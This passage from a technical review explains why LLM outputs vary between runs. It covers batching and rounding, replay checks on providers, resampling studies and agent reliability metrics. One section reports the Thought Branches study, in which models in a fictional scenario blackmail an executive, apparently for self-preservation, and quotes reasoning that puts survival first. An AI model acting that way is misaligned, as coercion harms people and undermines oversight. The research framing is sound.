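The best-known test of this is in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Horace He and colleagues gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

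The first 102 tokens were the same in every run, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. Those eight runs can account for at most eight of the 80 texts, so most of the variety must have come from later splits. Predicting the most common full text would have been right less than 8% of the time, while predicting "Queens" at this point would have been right more than 99% of the time.

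The researchers then changed the serving software so that the arithmetic for one request no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. They kept the model, prompt and temperature the same, so this is good evidence that batch size caused the variation, although they report the test for only one prompt and one model.

### How other people's requests can change a word

The effect works in five steps.

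1. Rounding makes the order of addition matter. Imagine a computer that keeps three digits. It adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds the result to 100, then adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.
2. The load on the server determines how many requests it groups into a batch.
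3. The size of the batch affects the order of addition. A graphics chip has many processing cores. In a large batch, each core can work through a whole sum for one request. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then add their partial results.
4. The scores shift slightly. The top token usually stays on top, but if two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can reverse their order.
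5. The rest of the reply can then change too.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured the last two steps on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server receiving six requests a second, and compared the first 512 tokens of each reply. Hundreds of tokens typically matched before the first difference, and some replies matched throughout. After the first difference, most replies quickly diverged.

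According to Thinking Machines Lab, the calculations that produce a language model's scores do not add numbers in an unpredictable order. Engineers often give such unpredictability as another explanation for differing outputs, because a chip's cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, and some operations do add the cores' results in the order they arrive. But when the lab's researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results matched exactly. They argue that a server running the same software on the same hardware will produce the same outputs if it receives exactly the same set of requests.

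If the result depends on the batch, the operator can log the batch and trace the cause. Nobody could do this if the result depended on which core finished first, because such tiny differences in timing aren't recorded.

Like batching, reusing stored work is a hidden condition that can affect a model's output. Servers often store the work a model has done on the opening of a text, such as the standing instructions at the start of every request to the support agent, and reuse it for later requests. Reuse changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass, which can change the order of addition. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this by sending requests one at a time, to rule out effects from batching. The outputs were identical token for token with the store switched off, but diverged when the server reused stored work. A customer who sends the same message twice could therefore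 get two different replies because the second request reuses work stored during the first.

The Feynman test shows that the things a user can see (the prompt, the model name, the temperature and perhaps a seed) are not a sufficient cause of the text. They do seem to be sufficient when combined with the hardware, software version, stored computations and batch sizes, all of which an operator could record. A service can therefore be deterministic as a whole and still give users varying replies that they cannot predict, because other people's requests are part of its prior state.

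The operator might not need to keep the other customers' messages. Gond and colleagues explain that a request's result normally depends on the shape of the batch, not on the contents of the other requests. Karvonen and colleagues mention an exception, the mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of its network. If each part can process only a limited number of tokens, a token's route can depend on the other tokens in the batch.

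The batch would also explain why a run produced "New York City" rather than "Queens, New York", but knowing this is about as useful as learning that the random draw behind a denial was 0.99. The near-tie between the two tokens is more useful to know, because it shows a developer where other runs are likely to diverge.

### How much the rounding matters

Rounding errors are larger when the computer uses fewer bits for each number. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps two or three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, compared the two formats on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using mathematics and programming problems. They ran every model at temperature zero in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two chip types, two or four chips, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32.

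The differences were greatest for reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, so near-ties have more chances to occur. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, attempted 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, or nearly three problems, and zero in FP32.

On a larger set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 varied by only 1.04 points across configurations, even though its replies to more than 90% of the problems diverged at some point. In FP32, replies to about 2% of the problems diverged.

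Yuan and colleagues give the probabilities for one of these splits. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was narrowly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. They attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads, an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab considers incomplete. Their experiment cannot settle whether it is complete, because they varied the batch and the hardware, which would change the order in either case.

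They also report that rounding adds variation to accuracy when the model samples at random, but how much it adds is doubtful. For the two reasoning models in BF16, accuracy on the 30 competition problems, averaged over 64 sampled runs, had standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.88 points across six configurations. New random draws alone could produce differences of about that size. Rounding probably undoes the effect of a shared seed, because once a single token changes, the rest of the run is in effect a new sample. This fits the result for one of the other models, whose average accuracy in FP32 was exactly the same in all six configurations.

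Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much the probabilities that models assign to tokens vary between runs. They gave four models general-knowledge questions, each in a batch of 2, 4, 8 or 16 with other randomly chosen questions, and ran each setting 50 times on four types of chip. They stopped comparing runs once the texts diverged, so that all the probabilities followed the same context. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was significant for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 and negligible near 0 or 1. The results were similar across models and chips.

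The softmax formula explains this pattern. The raw scores varied by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but at temperature 1 a small change δ in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If rounding raises the support agent's score for escalation by 0.05, the probability of escalation rises from 0.202 to about 0.210. The same increase in the score for denial raises its probability by only about 0.001.

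Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding probably also has a noticeable effect on sampled text. This holds when an engineer replays a seed, but rounding affects rates much less. In 1,000 identical requests, a probability of 0.210 gives about 210 escalations instead of 202, a smaller difference than the random draws would produce. Rounding would distort a measured rate only if it shifted the scores in the same direction on most requests.

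The two studies found opposite effects of batch size, but they measured different things. Yuan and colleagues compared different chips and numbers of chips, and found more variation with smaller batches. Fu and colleagues repeated runs on a single chip, varying the other questions in the batch, and found more variation with larger batches.

### Unstable answers, stable scores

Single answers become even less stable when random sampling is switched back on. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. The table gives some of their results on a general-knowledge test.

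| Model | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 53% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 11% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 98% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 94% | 80.5% |

Yet overall accuracy hardly changed between repetitions. Even for Llama-3-8B at temperature 1, which answered only 11% of questions consistently, the standard deviation of accuracy over ten repetitions was 0.6 points. The effects of the random draws largely cancel out over a whole test, as they do for the number of escalations in 1,000 identical requests.

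The test for consistency is fairly lenient. Pinhanez and colleagues treat passing it as equivalent to giving the same answer 99% of the time, but a model that gave the same answer only 90% of the time would still pass on about 74% of questions. Consistency also doesn't show that an answer is right. At temperature 0.3, Llama-3.3-70B gave the same wrong answer at least nine times on 18% of the questions.

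A stable rate is not enough for some purposes. Pinhanez and colleagues point out that in many countries, a company that gives customers different answers to identical questions may face claims of deception or discrimination. The support agent could deny the expected share of refunds and still expose the company to such claims.

Measured rates are also stable only if the tester takes enough samples. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), an audit of how models interpret prompt structure, found that its conclusions could change when only the sample of repeated outputs differed.

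### What exact repetition costs

Software is *batch-invariant* if a request gets the same result whatever the size of its batch. Such software has to add numbers in the same order every time, so it cannot always use the fastest method. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a small model, an ordinary server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42. The researchers had made little effort to speed up the batch-invariant software.

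LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, added the method as an option. Gond and colleagues found that the server produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second with this option on, depending on the workload. *Same Request, Different Answer* points out that SGLang's own speed tests ran with the reuse of stored work switched off, so its published figures leave out part of the slowdown.

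The option also slows down requests from customers who do not need it. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in the ordinary way, the server produced 931 tokens a second. If just one of the requests had to be repeatable, all 11 had to use the slower arithmetic, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second.

Their alternative, LLM-42, relies on flips being rare. The server generates a few dozen tokens by the ordinary fast method. The same model then checks them in a block of fixed size, so it always adds the numbers in the same order. If the model picks the same tokens again, the server releases them to the user. Otherwise, the server keeps the tokens before the first difference, uses the token from the check at that point, discards the rest and continues from there. Requests that do not need to be repeatable skip the check.

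When one request in 11 needed the check, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, slightly fewer than the ordinary server. In the worst workload, where every request needed the check, the system recomputed about 11% of tokens. Gond and colleagues tested LLM-42 only on a model with 8 billion weights.

FP32 makes flips rarer but does not remove their cause. Yuan and colleagues say it also doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, but up to 3.4% of replies still diverge.

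### Checking a provider by replay

A customer who pays for a certain model has no simple way to tell whether the provider is running it. The provider could save money by *quantising* the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Karvonen and colleagues report that testers compared companies serving the open model Kimi K2. On rough measures of how the model called tools, some companies' versions matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time.

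Their method relies on seeded runs being nearly repeatable. The checker needs the provider's seed and a trusted copy of the model. She feeds the prompt and the whole reply into the model, computes the score of every candidate token at each position, and adds the noise that the provider's sampler should have used. If the provider's token does not have the highest total, she records how far its total is below the highest.

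In the earlier example of sampling with noise, the totals were 2.25 for escalate, 2.1 for lookup, 1.2 for clarify and −0.5 for deny. If the provider reports "lookup", the gap from the highest total is 0.15, which might be an unusually large rounding error. If it reports "deny", the gap is 2.75, which is very hard to explain by rounding. A single small gap is weak evidence, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

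Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 2,000 prompts. When the provider had quantised the weights to 4 bits, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish its output from an honest provider's almost perfectly. Storing the model's intermediate results in 8 bits, a subtler change, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A simpler check, which measures only the average probability of the provider's tokens, needs no seed, but a dishonest provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right.

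The method works best when both sides use the same chips and software. For one of the three models, the checker could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1 when she had to allow for different types of chip. Switching between two legitimate pieces of serving software also changed that model's results about as much as the 8-bit saving did. Karvonen and colleagues leave users to decide whether such a difference is harmless noise or a departure from the model they asked for.

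The check can be stricter when the hardware and software match exactly. In *EigenAI*, the operator gives the user a receipt recording the seed and sampling settings, and anyone with the right equipment can confirm that they produce the output. Shah does not assume such a match for hosted services, and his tool for replaying agents reports how often the replayed actions matched the originals.

### Whether outputs should repeat

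Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that exact repetition is the wrong goal. They say a language model represents a distribution of possible replies, and that reducing it to one reply hides what a tester most needs to know. They would rather see the same replies appear at the same rates, or at least keep their meaning when the wording changes.

They report that testing with a single repeatable run underestimates what models can do and how often they fail. Methods that sample several lines of reasoning lose accuracy without randomness, and rare but dangerous outputs show up only over many samples. At temperature zero, for example, the support agent would look up the order every time, so 1,000 test runs would probably contain no denials, while 1,000 runs at temperature 1 would contain about 19.

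These are good reasons to test a system at temperatures above zero as well, but they are not objections to repeatable arithmetic. A developer can sample with 1,000 different seeds, find the 19 denials, and replay any of them to study it. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repetition is extremely valuable for finding bugs and for some audits.

Batch-invariant software also leaves intact the variety they want to protect. The split of 992 to eight in the Feynman test reflects how the server grouped requests, not the probabilities the model gave the two continuations. If those probabilities were nearly equal, as the flip suggests, sampling at temperature 1 would have produced the two continuations about equally often.

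One of their worries is still valid despite this reply. If an attacker finds a message that gets past the safety rules of a perfectly repeatable system, that message will work every time. An operator can reduce this risk by sampling with a new secret seed for each request.

Joshi and colleagues also report that models often fail when someone rewords a standard prompt or reorders its parts, even if they look perfectly reliable on the original. Repeating the standard prompt would never reveal these failures. The support agent might give the same reply to one customer's message 1,000 times and still treat the next customer differently because she describes the same fault in other words.

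## Experiments that restart a run partway and compare the outcomes

Repeating a whole request shows how often each outcome occurs, but not when in the run it became likely. To find out, researchers stop a run partway, keep what the model has written so far, and have it write the rest many times. They call this *resampling*. Resampling from successive points in the run shows where the distribution of final outcomes changes.

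Suppose the support agent writes out its reasoning before it acts, and in one run it denies a refund for a kettle. An engineer restarts that run 100 times from the beginning and 100 times after each sentence of the reasoning. The table gives invented results.

| Last sentence kept | Share of continuations that end in a denial |
|---|---|
| None, only the customer's message | 0.20 |
| "She bought the kettle forty days ago." | 0.20 |
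| "It stopped working last week." | 0.20 |
| "The thirty-day limit applies." | 0.80 |
| "I should be polite about this." | 0.80 |
| "I will deny the claim." | 0.99 |

With 100 continuations, chance alone could move a rate of 0.20 by several hundredths, but not to 0.80. The rate before a sentence is an average over everything the agent might write next. If the agent writes in a fifth of continuations that the limit applies, the other continuations must lead to a denial only 5% of the time, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. So the outcome was still uncertain after the customer's message, and the random draws that produced one sentence largely determined it. A reader could not have learned this from the log of the original run, which contains all five sentences, and might just as easily have attributed the denial to the forty days.

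### Forks at single tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues developed the method in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) to test whether a single token can change a model's final answer. They applied it to GPT-3.5 in four steps.

1. The model writes a reply, taking the most probable token each time.
2. At every position in the reply, the researchers list up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%.
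3. The model writes 30 continuations from each of these tokens.
4. A second model picks out the final answer in each continuation, and the researchers estimate how likely each answer was at each position.

In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Up to the 34th token, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The reply then named Mia Sara, who was born on that day in a different year, and continuations from that point overwhelmingly gave her as the answer. In a physics problem, the reply set out a calculation that comes to 8.9, the correct answer, but gave the result as 9.8. The model had given the digit 9 a probability of 54% and the digit 8 a probability of 29%, so with random sampling a single draw could have decided whether the answer was right.

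Other forks came in less obvious places. In a problem about electricity use, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model wrote an opening bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead, both of which were wrong.

Bigelow and colleagues analysed 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They found sudden changes in 63% of replies to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of replies to general-knowledge questions, and none of the replies to a simple puzzle about coin flips. Most replies without a sudden change had one dominant answer throughout.

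Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that a reply would reach its end without the sampler picking a token that greatly changed the likely answers. The average was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. The chance can be this low even if such a token is unlikely at any given point, because a long reply has many points where one could be picked. But the estimates may be noisy, because they weighted each sampled continuation by its probability, so one or two likely continuations could dominate a group of 30.

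Noise is a general problem for this method because resampling takes a lot of compute, which limits the number of samples. Analysing a single reply took about a million tokens. *Forking Fast* (2026), which tries to recover the same curves from fewer samples, also describes long stable stretches separated by sharp changes. But with 20 continuations at each point, the measured rate will differ by 0.2 or more between neighbouring points over a quarter of the time, even if the true rate stays at 0.5.

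A model's uncertainty about its next token can be a misleading guide to where the forks are, though using it takes much less computation than restarting the run at many points. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives the example of a 67,000-character geometry solution by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. In the first quarter, the model repeatedly got a calculation wrong and corrected it, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer swung between 0.62 and 1. Later in the solution, every continuation reached the right answer. The model was still highly uncertain about many tokens there, but only because it could have worded the same point in several ways.

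A reader also can't identify forks by how important a word looks. In an example from *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its sum. When the researchers altered the model so that it wrote "invited" instead, it counted the host and got the right answer. They present this as an illustration, not as proof that the comma caused the mistake.

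### One reasoning trace against many

A model's written reasoning often seems to explain its action. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues tested such explanations in *Thought Branches* (2025), using a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail an executive over his affair, apparently to protect itself. They took 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations for each sentence in these traces.

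Removing a sentence once is often not enough, because the model may express the same idea a few lines later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace, and counted the attempts. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after roughly one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcomes. With only two outcomes, each about equally likely, an effect of this size would shift the probability of each by two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive to threaten him, had larger effects.

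Someone who read only one of these traces would probably conclude that the model blackmailed the executive because it wanted to survive. The experiment is good evidence that the statement about survival had little effect on what the model did. But self-preservation may still have played a part, because every continuation included the original prompt. Testing that would require changing the prompt.

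Macar and colleagues also compared two ways of changing a trace. They either inserted a sentence from elsewhere, such as a handwritten expression of doubt, or resampled until the model itself wrote a sentence with that meaning. The inserted sentences had little effect on the rate of blackmail, while some of the model's own sentences reduced it to zero. Models tended to ignore or overwrite text that did not fit. However, a doubtful sentence in the model's own words may also mention another course of action, so the doubt might not explain the whole effect.

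Some influences are spread across a trace and have no branching point, so an investigator would not find one sentence responsible. The same researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening of the trace into a prompt *without* the hint and sampled 100 endings. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many choices in the trace. For instance, the model wrote "Wait", which often signals a change of mind, 30% less often when it had seen the hint.

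For decisions like these, it may be better to study many traces lightly than one intensively. Macar and colleagues tested how Qwen3-8B screened job applicants. They generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name, restarted each trace once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified strongly favoured rejection. Knowing which kinds of sentence tend to sway the model is more useful for predicting its next decision than knowing the turning point of a single run.

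### What a restart measures

Restarting a run at one step also redraws every later step, so an irrelevant step can seem to matter. Mahale (2026) demonstrates this in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* with a simulated chain of four steps. The second step retrieves one of two documents at random, and the fourth, a tool call, follows the document nine times in ten. The outcome score depends equally on these two steps and not at all on the first and third.

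Mahale considers a run that scored 1. The table's third column gives the average score after redrawing a step and everything after it, minus the actual score. The last column, calculated from the same chain, gives the change in the expected score once each step's actual result is known.

| Step | Influence on the score | Redrawn score minus actual score | Change in expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
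| 1 | None | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2, retrieval | Direct, and through the tool call | −0.50 | +0.45 |
| 3 | None | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4, tool call | Direct | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The measure in the third column makes the useless first step look as important as the retrieval, because restarting from the first step also resamples the retrieval. Comparing each point with the next, as Bigelow and colleagues do, avoids this mistake.

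Mahale instead proposes redrawing one step and reusing the recorded random draws for all later steps. Both irrelevant steps then get an effect of exactly zero. But the retrieval also gets zero in about one run in ten, when the tool call goes against the document and the tool call's effect on the score cancels the retrieval's. A zero in one run therefore does not prove that a step had no effect.

Two sound methods can also pick out different steps. Shah's method looks for the last step at which a redraw could still have changed the outcome, and in 60 simulated runs it always selected the tool call. Mahale's method selected the retrieval in 52 of them. He considers neither answer wrong, since the first method identifies when the outcome became inevitable and the second identifies which step made the difference. Anyone who names "the cause" of a denial in an incident report should specify which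 of these they mean.

Resampling also can't measure the importance of a step that always produces the same action, because redrawing the step changes nothing and its measured effect is always zero. To measure its importance, the engineer has to change the input to that step or force a different action.

### Outcomes that the input nearly settles

Such steps can occur even when the sampler draws at random. If one token's score is 7 points above the second-highest and all other tokens have negligible probability, the sampler will choose it about 99.9% of the time at temperature 1. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found signs of this in real models. They told a model how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number in 100 flips. They then simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted bias, reported the result to the model, and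 repeated the process.

Cui and Yu found that, at a temperature of 1, GPT-4o-mini's predictions eventually got stuck at all heads or all tails, and which of these they reached depended heavily on the starting number. This is what would happen if the model simply multiplied the number of heads by ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B ended with the same spread of predictions whatever the starting number, which suggests that their answers to the same question varied. When the question was about life expectancy, the starting number made no difference to the final spread for any of the six models tested. Cui and Yu used only these two tasks, and their test is indirect. It would have been simpler to ask the same question 100 times. Still, their result suggests that a model can have a nearly surefire disposition in one kind of decision and a probabilistic one in another.

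Decisions can also form before the model writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call a tool, and in some cases the probe succeeded before the first token of reasoning. When they altered the activity to push the model towards the other decision, the model switched in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) sampled eight responses from each of many partly written reasoning traces. Even a very short opening usually determined whether the model would refuse a request, and later reasoning rarely reversed this.

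The reasoning can still affect the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes 396 trials that combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different action. The model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the action that matched the reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the action that matched the prompt. The two findings are compatible, because an early internal state may lead the model to write certain reasoning, and that text may then lead to the action.

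The input or the first few sentences therefore settle some outcomes, while a few later random draws settle others. One run is a good guide to the next only when the outcome is settled early.

### How restarts differ from deployment

A mismatched prompt and trace would almost never occur in a real conversation, so a model's response to one may be weak evidence of its normal behaviour. Resampling from text that the model wrote itself reduces this problem. But researchers often choose runs to restart because they ended in blackmail or because the answers varied, so the results may not hold for more typical runs.

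Restarting an agent's run also requires restoring the outside systems it acted on. If the support agent has already paid a refund, the engineer can restart from just before the payment only if she has a copy of the order database from that moment. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) requires exact reproduction of the environment for its replay method. Even a good copy doesn't show how customers would have reacted to a different message.

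*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the method to search agents. It removes one document from a list of ten, replays the search from that step, and attributes any difference in outcome to the missing document. With random sampling, attributing a difference to the document would require several replays with it and several without it.

Because some commercial models do not return their full reasoning, outsiders often cannot restart a run partway. They can still repeat whole tasks and see which failures recur.

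### Consistent errors and varying errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. A model that always chooses the same wrong option scores 0, while a score near 1 means that nearly all the error comes from variation between runs.

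As an example, three invented agents each succeed in 90% of runs overall. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a task with success rate p has a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p).

| Success rates on individual tasks | Share of error from variance | Chance that eight runs of a randomly chosen task all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0.90 | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 0.80 | 58% |
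| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 0 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Since harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but more of their error came from variance.

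The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models got larger, the share fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. An agent can rarely average several attempts once its actions have consequences, because it cannot undo the first one.

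Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that a ratio doesn't measure how large the error is. For example, if the first agent in the table improves from a 90% to a 99% success rate on every task, it fails a tenth as often, yet its error-incoherence rises from 0.90 to 0.99. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments error-incoherence stays level or falls as models grow, and that the results cannot support predictions about far more capable systems.

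*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about long reasoning. For many questions, a long argument may be able to make more of the options look plausible than a short one. The greater variation would then come from the questions rather than the models.

A member of the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications, and said that the measure concerns whether errors are consistent *across* samples, not within one. This matters for the conclusion about accidents because if a model blackmails someone in 30% of runs, much of that counts as variance even if the model carries out a careful plan in each of those runs. The measure is more useful for prediction. When a high share of the error comes from variance, an observer may be able to forecast the failure rate on a task but not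 which run will fail.

### Success in run after run

A customer who relies on an agent every day needs it to succeed repeatedly. If each run succeeds with a probability of 0.9 and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, from pass^k, which measures success across k attempts at the same task.

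As the table shows, the average alone does not determine pass^k. Real agents always complete some tasks, never complete others and sometimes complete the rest. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running on a Claude Sonnet model passed 19.3% of individual runs across 87 tasks. It passed all five runs on 13.8% of the tasks, compared with the roughly 0.03% expected if every task had the same 19.3% success rate. But it passed 24 tasks at least once and only 12 of those every time, so a single success was weak evidence that it would succeed again.

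As in the earlier multiple-choice tests, the average can be steady while individual results vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and varied on the other 16. Yet its overall quality score, out of 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points between runs.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times each on general-assistant tasks and customer-service tasks such as refunds. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. All the models scored low, including recent ones, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar types of action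 in each run but in a different order.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the models that allowed it, so the variation in those models came from sources other than random sampling, such as batching. Reasoning models did not offer that setting, so random sampling may also have contributed to their variation. The agents might vary more at the higher temperatures that many deployed systems use.

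A stronger model is sometimes much more reliable. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, at diagnosing the causes of software failures, with three attempts at each case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol. But the share solved in some attempts and not in others fell from between 32% and 36% with Luna to 7% or 8% with Sol. With Luna, one agent scored between 62% and 76% depending on the attempt, so a company that tested it once could easily have chosen the wrong agent.

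## Experiments on whether measured tendencies predict behaviour

Repeating a task shows how often a system fails at that task, but a company about to give the support agent new work needs to know whether a tendency measured on some tasks will also appear on others. Evaluators call such a tendency a *propensity*, to distinguish it from a capability, which is something the system is able to do. An agent may be able to work out that a refund is due and still tend to refuse it.

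### A formula for having enough of a tendency but not too much

More of an ability usually helps, but a system can have too much or too little of a tendency. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each question a band of tendency levels, and predicts that a system whose level is inside the band will probably succeed. In one example, a system chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is the best choice because it is worth $15 on average, compared with $10 and $5 for the others. An overcautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. On a scale of risk aversion from about −3 to 3, this question's band is −3 to 1.

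Their formula for the probability of success is

P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here θ is the system's position on the scale, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the band, and r is half its width. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) rises from 0 to 1. The first factor is small when θ is far below the band, and the second is small when θ is far above it. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The slope a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1 sets how sharply the probability falls at the band's edges, and it is larger for narrower bands.

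For the gambling question with a = 1, half the width is 2, so a′ = exp(0.5), or about 1.649, and the divisor is about 0.930.

| Risk aversion (θ) | First factor | Second factor | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (middle of the band) | 0.964 | 0.964 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.839 | 0.90 |
| 1 (upper edge) | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.036 | 0.04 |

If a question has no upper limit, the second factor is 1 and the formula becomes the standard curve testers use for abilities.

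A law like this can predict the total across many answers without determining any single one, just as the softmax probabilities predicted the number of escalations in 1,000 requests. If a system's risk aversion is 1, its answer to one such question is almost a coin toss, but it should get about 537 of 1,000 right. A count of 900 would be a good reason to reject either the risk-aversion estimate or the formula, whether or not a seed determined each answer.

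As with the three agents that each succeeded in 90% of runs, the rate does not show whether a system varies on every question or always gets the same ones wrong. If it always gets the same ones wrong, a better description of the questions could make it possible to predict each answer.

### From purpose-built questions to exams

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. For each tendency they created about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that a wrong answer would reflect the tendency and not a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 assigned each question its band, following a written scale. The researchers then tested twelve models from OpenAI and several open-weight families, with no special instructions and with seven instructions ranging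 from a strong push one way to a strong push the other. For each setting, they found the value of θ that made the model's right and wrong answers most probable.

The measured tendency usually followed the instructions. For colour, the correlation was at least 0.92 in all twelve models. Introversion was harder to shift. Its correlation reached 0.9 in only four models and was 0.12 in a Nemotron model. The models also differed without special instructions. Llama 3.2 was strongly inclined to take risks (−2.79), while a small DeepSeek model leaned cautious (1.10).

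The researchers next used 360 reading-comprehension questions that they had not written themselves. Half had no answer in the accompanying passage, so a model that tends to answer every question should do badly on those. The researchers trained a separate program to predict which questions a model would get right, using ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities and, in some versions, of one or more tendencies.

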